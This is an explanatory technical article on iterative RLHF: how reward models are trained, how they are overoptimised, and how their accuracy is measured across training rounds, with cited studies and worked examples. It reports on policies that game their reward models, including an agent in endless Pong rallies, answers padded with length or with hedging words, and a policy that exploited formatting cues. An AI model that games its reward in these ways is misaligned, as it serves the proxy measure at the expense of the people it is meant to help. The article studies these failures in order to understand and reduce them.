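# Iterative RLHF and the reliability of the reward model across training rounds

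## How iterative RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then trains to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In iterative RLHF, developers repeat this cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest answers, refitting the reward model, and training the language model again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, and notes that by 2026 leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training. In this cycle, the language model learns from people only through the reward model's scores, so it can also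 learn the mistakes in those scores.

### The policy and the reward model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement-learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The action is an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ denotes its probability. The starting policy in RLHF is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

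The second model is the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Developers usually make it from a language model too, replacing the last layer with one that outputs the score, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered*. Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people could read, and the reward model supplies them.

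Developers can ask people to score answers or compare them, and comparisons tend to be more consistent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to the true numerical rewards, probably because the scale of those rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better. However, Chaudhari and colleagues cite evidence that annotators agree with one another no more often when they compare than when they rate. A comparison also carries little information, because it records which answer a person preferred but not why.

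### From comparisons to scores

To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ as

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_0) - r(x, y_1))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Suppose the reward model gives one answer 2.0 and the other 1.0. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer is then $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A gap of 3 points gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win.

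The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, so a score has no natural zero, and the raw scores of two separately trained reward models are not directly comparable.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the answer the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss to minimise is

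$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}\right]$$

averaged over all comparisons. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the answer with 2.0 points and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. A confident wrong prediction therefore costs much more than a confident right one.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation, in which the score stands for whatever the annotators were responding to in the answers they saw, so they need not have a number in mind for every answer. Many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well, and the data do not determine the scores of answers outside the range the annotators saw. This does little harm while the reward model scores answers similar to those in its training data, but policy training soon produces answers that are not.

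### Training the policy

The policy trains to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the starting policy. The standard objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

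$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. Lowering $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference to get a higher score.

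The exact solution of this objective shows how much depends on the scores. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, give it as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Real training only approximates this solution, because summing over all possible answers is infeasible. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their scores differ by one point, the ideal policy produces the higher-scored one about 7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. This ratio is the same whether the extra point reflects real quality or an error in the reward model.

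### One round, and what can go wrong in it

One round of RLHF puts these pieces together:

1. The policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and annotators mark the better answer in each pair.
2. Developers train the reward model on these comparisons.
3. The policy writes further answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable, subject to the KL penalty.

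Nobody labels anything in step 3. The reward model was trained on the starting policy's answers, but it scores answers from a policy that is moving away from them. This mismatch is called distribution shift, and it can be large. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic training run in which the trained policy's probability for an answer was, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the starting policy's.

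The typical result is overoptimisation, which means training past the point where true quality starts to fall even though the reward model's score still rises. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements of true quality are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then trained the policy against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

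For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a smaller $b$ lets the policy move further before quality declines. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed with size. Gao and colleagues attribute $b$ mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model may infer that longer is better without limit, and the policy will pass the length at which this stops being true. The KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments. It affected the gold score much as stopping the training early did, though they warn that this finding may depend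 on the settings.

These experiments studied a single round. The proxy was a frozen reward model, meaning that it stayed the same while the policy kept changing. For several rounds Gao and colleagues offer only a calculation. Divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches, with a new reward model for each, and assume that $a$ and $b$ stay constant and that the stretches add up. The final gold score is then

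$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

which exceeds the one-round score by $b\,d \log k$. Ten rounds would add about $2.3\,b\,d$. The formula cannot hold for unlimited $k$, and its assumption of constant $a$ and $b$ amounts to assuming that every retrained reward model withstands optimisation as well as the one before it. Nothing in a one-round experiment can test that, and Gao and colleagues listed RLHF over several rounds as future work. They also varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so their results do not tell a developer how many new comparisons a further round needs.

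### Why practitioners began to iterate

Researchers saw the need for fresh comparisons before RLHF was applied to chatbots. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Their main method instead gathered comparisons throughout training, on the agent's current behavior. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic paper, later reported a similar problem with language models. The reward models became less robust and less well calibrated at high scores. Poorer calibration means that their predicted probabilities matched people's actual choices less closely. The researchers suspected that the training data contained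 too few high-quality answers, the kind that a policy trained to score highly should produce. So they had annotators compare answers from their best policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained new reward models and policies, and proposed to repeat this indefinitely.

### The loop and its three choices

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the loop out in a general form. Slightly simplified, it runs:

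```
policy[0] = starting policy

for k = 1, 2, ..., number of rounds:
    write two answers to each prompt with policy[k-1]
    ask annotators which answer is better  ->  new_data[k]

    data      = CHOOSE_DATA(new_data[1], ..., new_data[k])
    model[k]  = train a reward model on data
    reward    = CHOOSE_REWARD(model[1], ..., model[k])

    start     = CHOOSE_START(policy[0], ..., policy[k-1])
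    policy[k] = train start to maximise reward, with a KL penalty

return the last policy
```

The three functions in capitals are decisions that every round forces on the developer.

`CHOOSE_DATA` determines which comparisons to keep. The developer can train the reward model on only the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample drawn from every round. Keeping all comparisons preserves annotators' judgments of earlier kinds of answer, but training the reward model takes more compute each round.

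`CHOOSE_REWARD` determines what the policy trains against. The obvious choice is the newest reward model. The developer can also run all the reward models so far and use their average score or, to be cautious, their lowest score, but this requires running $k$ models at once. Averaging the models' weights instead produces a single model, so only one model has to run.

`CHOOSE_START` sets the policy from which each round of training starts. Returning to the original starting policy discards any bad habits learned in earlier rounds, but also the rest of that training. Continuing from the latest policy keeps the training along with its faults, and that policy's answers may also have lost so much variety that further training changes little. The two policies can also be blended. The KL penalty may measure distance from the chosen starting point, which lets the policy drift further from the original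 over several rounds than the penalty in any one round would suggest. Wolf and colleagues found that all three choices affect the outcome, and that the choice of data has a dramatic effect.

### Offline, periodic and online schedules

Developers also have to decide how often to update. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares three schedules in experiments.

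Offline RLHF is a single round. The starting policy writes all the answers, and the developer then trains one reward model and one policy.

Periodic RLHF retrains the reward model and the policy after each large set of comparisons. In the DeepMind experiments, a period lasted 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons. At the end of each period, a new reward model was trained on all the comparisons so far, and a new policy was trained against it, both starting from their original parameters. The new policy then wrote the answers for the next period. Shorter periods keep the data closer to the current policy, but each period requires training both models from the start again.

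After every batch of 64 prompts, online RLHF makes a small update to the existing reward model and then to the existing policy, instead of retraining either from scratch.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Bai and colleagues call their method "online", but they trained new models in each iteration, so it is periodic in DeepMind's terms. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has only two categories, and its online category includes any scheme that can collect more comparisons while it runs.

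### Loops without a separate reward model

Some iterative methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It uses the same loss as a reward model but replaces the score with $\beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, which measures how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. In iterated DPO, the latest policy writes new pairs, a person or a model labels them, and training continues. Overoptimisation can still occur. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fitted by Gao and colleagues also describes how the win rates of such methods change with KL divergence. Because DPO has no separate reward model, iterated DPO can show how a reward model's accuracy changes from round to round only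 when developers keep an explicit one, as Dong and colleagues did by labelling pairs with a preference model they had trained beforehand.

When a reward model remains in the loop, its accuracy can refer to that of a frozen model or a retrained one. A frozen reward model may get steadily worse at ranking the answers of newer policies, while one retrained on data that include those answers gets better. Retraining is still difficult because answers from a stronger policy may be harder to tell apart, and annotators who share a blind spot will pass it on in every round. The loop could make the reward model more reliable, keep its reliability about the same, or entrench its errors.

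## How a reward model's accuracy is measured from round to round

After several rounds of RLHF, a developer has several reward models and answers from several policies. Each reward model has a separate ranking accuracy on each policy's answers, and a table can list the accuracy for each pair of reward model and policy.

### The accuracy table

Let $A[i,j]$ be the ranking accuracy of round $i$'s reward model on pairs from round $j$'s policy, meaning the policy that writes the answers annotators compare in round $j$. The developer keeps these test pairs out of the reward models' training data. An invented example with three rounds might look like this:

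| | Round 1 pairs | Round 2 pairs | Round 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 reward model | 82% | 65% | 56% |
| Round 2 reward model | 82% | 69% | 58% |
| Round 3 reward model | 82% | 69% | 60% |

The top row shows the accuracy of a frozen reward model, which falls from 82% to 56% as the policy changes. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each retrained reward model's accuracy on its own round, which also falls, but only to 60%. Each column compares all the reward models on one fixed test set. On round 3's pairs, retraining raises accuracy from 56% to 60%, but on round 1's pairs accuracy stays at 82%, so a developer who kept reusing the first test set would see no change.

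The diagonal doesn't show how a reward model's accuracy changes during policy training. The policy trained against round 1's reward model writes round 2's pairs, so by the end of that training the reward model's on-policy accuracy is $A[1,2]$, or 65%, well below the 82% on the diagonal. The entries below the diagonal show whether newer reward models still rank older kinds of answer correctly, which matters most if the developer trains on only the newest comparisons.

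### Closer pairs and noisy labels

Entries are directly comparable only within a column, where the pairs and labels are the same. Different columns use different pairs, and later pairs are usually harder. Policy training concentrates probability on high-scoring answers, so two answers from a later policy are often both good, and an annotator's choice between them is closer to random.

Suppose that the true rewards of the two answers differ by 2 in every round 1 pair, by 1 in round 2 and by 0.5 in round 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator then picks the better answer 88%, 73% and 62% of the time. Even a perfect ranker can agree with a single label no more often than that. Call this ceiling $s$, and let $q$ be the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly. The reward model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

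$$\text{acc} = q\,s + (1-q)(1-s), \qquad q = \frac{\text{acc} - (1-s)}{2s - 1}$$

The diagonal's fall from 82% to 60% then corresponds to ordering 92% and 91% of pairs correctly, which is almost no change. Converting the whole table gives:

| Share ordered correctly ($q$) | Round 1 pairs | Round 2 pairs | Round 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 reward model | 92% | 82% | 74% |
| Round 2 reward model | 92% | 91% | 83% |
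| Round 3 reward model | 92% | 91% | 91% |

The frozen reward model really has become worse. On round 3's pairs, it is 17 points behind the retrained one, although their measured accuracies differed by only 4 points. Close pairs shrink real differences between reward models and magnify sampling error. With 1,000 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which becomes about 6 points in $q$. Estimating $q$ as precisely in round 3 as in round 1 would take about 16 times as many pairs.

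A developer can estimate the ceiling by collecting two labels for each pair. Annotators who choose independently agree with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which is 79% in round 1 of the example and 53% in round 3. Taking the majority of five labels would raise the round 3 ceiling from 62% to 72%. Neither method detects an error that all the annotators make, because their labels still agree.

Real pairs also vary in how close they are. Reward models tend to make most of their mistakes on close pairs, where the labels are also noisiest, so using one average ceiling for a mixed test set overestimates $q$. The correction matters for the accuracies that Anthropic and Meta measured against human choices. In experiments where a gold reward model always prefers the answer it scores higher, $s$ is 1 and the measured accuracy equals $q$, although close pairs may still be harder to order.

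### Fixed benchmarks and on-policy tests

Experiments on separate datasets show why both rows and columns matter. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained reward models on one set of comparisons and tested them on others. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 77.5% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, its training dataset, and an average of 65.6% on five other datasets. On one of these, Anthropic's HH-RLHF set of human comparisons, it scored 58.0%, while a model trained on HH-RLHF scored 70.4%. About 7 points of the roughly 20-point drop from UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF therefore reflect a harder or noisier test set, and about 12 reflect the disadvantage of training on different data. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, the UltraFeedback model scored 74.4%, about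 the same as the 74.1% scored by a model trained on Arena data.

These datasets differ in both prompts and answers. In iterative RLHF, the prompts may stay the same while the answers change, which is probably more damaging than a change in prompts. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* that reward models were more sensitive to unfamiliar answers than to unfamiliar prompts.

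A fixed benchmark can rank reward models in nearly the opposite order from an on-policy test. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from the starting policy and pairs from UltraFeedback. A gold reward model labeled all the pairs.

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
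|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A developer choosing by the fixed test set would pick the reward model that is worst on the answers the policy writes. Mixing the data avoided most of this conflict. When half the prompts came from each source, the reward model came within 2 points of the best one on the policy's pairs and lost less than half a point on UltraFeedback.

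On-policy pairs are not always a better test, however. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the gold reward model for the other nine, and the researchers checked how well a model's accuracy predicted the gold reward lost by training against it instead of the gold model. For PPO, the rank correlation was 0.61 when accuracy was measured on a standard benchmark's answers and 0.65 when it was measured on answers from the policy's starting model, a difference within the reported uncertainty. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, accuracy on the starting model's answers was a worse predictor than accuracy on the benchmark's.

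The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the better answer in each pair came from the top of the gold ranking and the worse one from the middle. A starting policy writes few such answers, and later policies should write more. This is a reason to test on pairs from the policy at the end of each round, with enough labels to tell good answers apart.

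### Why accuracy alone does not predict a good policy

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas policy training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues measure this spread with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's answers to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two answers' scores:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\right]$$

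If the reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, training does little to favour one over another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\operatorname{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance of the scores for each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting this variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still give scores with a variance close to zero.

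In one experiment, compressing the gold scores without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. True reward rose more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with on-policy accuracy. The negative correlation does not show that accuracy is harmful, because the comparison covered only six reward models, including the one designed to be perfectly accurate but have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse.

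Reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that the best reward model for one starting policy can be a poor one for another. A reward model that gave clearly different scores to round 1's answers may therefore give nearly equal scores to round 3's, so a developer who measures accuracy each round has reason to measure variance too.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 1,865 prompts, most of which ask the reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. This is expected, since best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores.

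Training with PPO gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, from the Tulu family of open models, against 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A reward model built from a Llama model scored 72.9 on the benchmark but raised the policy's average only to 54.5, while one built from the policy's own family scored 49.8 and raised it to 60.2. Among reward models from the same family, trained on prompts similar to those used in PPO, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7 all led to policy averages between 59.5 and 60.7. Only very low benchmark scores predicted a poor policy, as when a reward model that scored 6.1 lowered the average to 38.0. A benchmark can therefore rule out a broken reward model, but it is a poor guide to which decent one will train the best policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even found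 a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of RLHF.

Reward models with equal accuracy can also make the same choices for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write an explanation before choosing an answer. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. Reward rose steadily when policies were trained with either model, but one policy kept improving on other tasks while the other collapsed. The reward model used to train the policy that collapsed had more often picked the right answer for a wrong reason, such as the answer's use of bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro, which judged the explanations, found wrong reasons behind 59% of that model's correct choices on one benchmark, compared with 40% for the other model. Two reward models are too few to establish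 the cause, but this pattern would appear if the policy learned to satisfy the wrong reasons.

Most accuracy tests also leave out ties, which should become more common as a policy's answers converge. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good answers. They split accuracy into two measures. With $u$ for true quality and $\epsilon$ for a small tolerance, these are

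$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\left(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\right)$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\left(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\right)$$

One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave a score of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, higher than Farah. On a set of questions with several correct answers, Skywork V1 scored 99.2% for discriminative ability and 42.4% for specificity. A policy trained on such scores learns to prefer some correct answers over others for no good reason.

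High reward variance helps the policy learn when it comes from differences between good and bad answers, but when it comes from differences between equally good answers, the policy learns the reward model's quirks. In one experiment, 80% of the reward model's training pairs favored following instructions and 20% favored hedging words such as "possibly". The policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedging words.

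Viswanathan and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping answers whose scores were probably equivalent and giving every answer in a group the same reward. Across 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction-following tests, the grouped rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 and showed no significant loss in the other 14. Each setting had only three runs, so this is weak evidence that grouping never hurts. In one setting, the average mathematics score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because a single run failed.

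### Calibration and the gap between proxy and gold scores

Accuracy counts a slightly overconfident mistake and a highly confident one equally. Calibration distinguishes them by comparing predicted probabilities with actual choices. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group predictions into bins by predicted probability, find the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

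Bai and colleagues found poor calibration at high scores, which a single average over all answers can hide. Policy training makes high-scoring answers common, so developers need to check them separately. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues from theory that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward answers. The ideal policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so an error at high rewards shifts far more probability than an equal error at low rewards.

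Where a gold reward model exists, researchers can also track the gap between the proxy and gold scores, after putting both on a common scale. This gap can grow while ranking accuracy stays the same. Suppose a new policy writes longer answers and the reward model gives each of them one undeserved point. The ranking within each pair stays the same, but the average proxy score is one point too high. Researchers can compare the two score distributions as well, using a distance measure such as maximum mean discrepancy. Human annotators don't provide a gold score, but developers can have them compare the new policy's answers with the old policy's and check whether the new policy wins as often as the reward model predicts.

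Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, made such measurements throughout a training run. The reward came from a frozen model with about 26 billion parameters that estimated the probability that a mathematical answer was correct. They had calibrated this model on 1,024 answers from other language models. They trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters for 100 steps, and at each step it wrote 8 answers to each of 32 problems. An answer key showed which of the 25,600 answers were correct, but it was not used to compute the reward.

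| On the policy's own answers | Calibrated reward | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The comparison judge used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities directly from the next-token predictions. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, can be high partly because some problems are easier than others. Among eight answers to the same problem with only one correct, the calibrated reward ranked the correct answer first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the comparison judge and 12.5% by chance.

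The gap between reward and truth stayed nearly flat, so this frozen reward remained reliable as the policy changed. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) also reports stable training against a frozen reward, with no late collapse in held-out accuracy. However, an uncalibrated version of its score shortened answers by 73% within 100 steps. Mathematics is a favourable case because answers are either right or wrong, and 100 steps is a short run.

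The calibration also did not hold on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems that it usually got wrong, the reward model's average estimate was 0.28, while the policy's true accuracy was 0.17. The AUROC was still 0.89, so the reward model usually scored correct answers above incorrect ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the reward model with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

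## Theory: why accuracy falls and when retraining restores it

Distribution shift can lower a reward model's accuracy because the model was trained on too few answers like the new policy's, or because it is too simple to fit old and new answers with the same parameters. New comparisons address both problems, but repeated retraining reliably leads to a good policy only under conditions that real systems may not meet.

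### Too little data, or too simple a model

The effect of missing data is easiest to see in a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Training such a model on comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the paired answers' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, 2026). The comparisons therefore provide information only about features on which the paired answers differ. If the starting policy's answers are all about the same length, the data hardly constrain the weight on length, so the scores of a later policy's much longer answers may be close to arbitrary.

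Solving this with more comparisons of the starting policy's answers would take too many samples to be practical. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so enough sampling would eventually produce any of them, but an answer with probability $e^{-25}$ turns up about once in 70 billion samples.

If the reward model is too simple, even unlimited data from the old policy do not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true human reward function is generally not among the functions the reward model can represent. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Let $\phi$ stand for the reward model's parameters and $L_\pi(\phi)$ for its average loss on pairs written by policy $\pi$. With unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers, training finds the parameters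 $\phi_1$ that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. A later policy $\pi_i$ needs the parameters $\phi_i$ that minimise $L_{\pi_i}$, and by definition

$$L_{\pi_i}(\phi_1) \ge L_{\pi_i}(\phi_i)$$

The two sides are equal if the policy has not changed or if the same parameters are best for both policies. A misspecified model generally has a different best fit for each policy, so the gap remains no matter how many of the old policy's answers people compare. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited reward-model data and reinforcement learning.

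The inequality concerns loss, which can rise while ranking accuracy stays the same, for example if the reward model exaggerates every difference between the new answers.

The Bradley-Terry model limits which preferences a reward model can represent, even if its network has billions of parameters and can fit very complicated functions. Suppose that annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the policy writes. If it writes only A and B, the best fit puts A about 0.41 points above B. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

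Collecting new comparisons is the direct remedy. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper one called importance weighting, which reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the new policy would be likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}$$

With unlimited data, minimising the weighted loss gives the same result as training on the new policy's pairs. With $N$ comparisons, a loss of at most $C$ per pair and weights of at most $W$, the excess loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

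$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as $N$ grows. Keeping the second term constant takes a number of comparisons proportional to $W^2$. With a shift as large as in the Anthropic run described earlier (a factor of $e^{25}$ for each answer), a pair would have a weight of about $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, and the bound would be useless. Shrinking the largest weights reduces the variance but introduces some bias. Importance weighting therefore suits small policy changes best, and larger ones call for new comparisons.

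### A worked example

A small constructed example shows how retraining helps and where it stops helping. Suppose that an answer is a single number $y$ with true utility

$$U(y) = y - \frac{y^2}{4}$$

Utility rises from 0 at $y = 0$ to 1 at $y = 2$, then falls back to 0 at $y = 4$. The policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1. The reward model is a straight line, so it cannot represent the peak.

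Least squares fits this line to the true utilities of the policy's answers. With $y = m + z$, where $z$ is an answer's deviation from the mean,

$$U(m+z) = \left(m - \frac{m^2}{4}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{m}{2}\right)z - \frac{z^2}{4}$$

Because the answers lie symmetrically around the mean, $z^2$ is uncorrelated with $z$, and the fitted slope is $1 - m/2$. The line is a good approximation only near the current answers.

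Each round of policy training moves the mean by $c$ times the slope. This follows from the KL-penalised objective when the penalty measures distance from the latest policy. Multiplying the policy's normal distribution by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ shifts its mean by the slope divided by $\beta$, so $c = 1/\beta$.

The table shows the result for $c = 1$, with utility calculated for the mean answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs from the current policy that the reward model orders correctly, with noise-free labels.

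| | Frozen: mean | Frozen: utility | Frozen: accuracy | Retrained: mean | Retrained: utility | Retrained: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0 | 0 | 99.8% |
| After round 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 92% | 1 | 0.75 | 92% |
| After round 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.94 | 76% |
| After round 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 8% | 1.75 | 0.98 | 64% |
| After round 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.2% | 1.875 | 0.996 | 57% |

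The frozen reward model keeps its slope of 1, so training moves the policy past the peak and down the other side. The reward model's score still rises by one point every round, which is overoptimisation in its simplest form. The retrained reward model flattens as the policy nears the peak, and the policy settles at 2.

The retrained model's accuracy nevertheless falls towards 50% while the policy improves. The larger of two numbers is the better answer only when their midpoint is below 2. As the policy approaches the peak at 2, more of its pairs have midpoints above it, and a linear reward model cannot rank pairs correctly on both sides. The labels contain no noise, so this decline is separate from the noise ceiling discussed earlier. A quadratic reward model could order every pair correctly in every round.

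Retraining also does not improve ranking accuracy before the policy reaches the peak. At a mean of 1.5, the original line with slope 1 and the refitted line with slope 0.25 order every pair the same way. Retraining still helps because the smaller slope slows the policy down, but a developer who measured only ranking accuracy would miss this benefit.

The loop works only if the policy does not move too far between retrainings. The distance from the best answer changes by a constant factor each round:

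$$m_{t+1} - 2 = \left(1 - \frac{c}{2}\right)(m_t - 2)$$

With $c = 2$, the policy reaches the best answer in one round. When $c$ is between 2 and 4, the policy overshoots but still settles, and at exactly 4 it alternates between 0 and 4 forever. With $c = 5$, it goes through 0, 5, −2.5 and 8.75, and each error is larger than the one before. The loop diverges even though the reward model gets fresh data and perfect labels every round. Because $c = 1/\beta$, the policy settles only if $\beta$ is above 0.25. To prevent this divergence, a developer can strengthen the KL penalty or retrain the reward model before the policy has moved so far.

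### Performative stability

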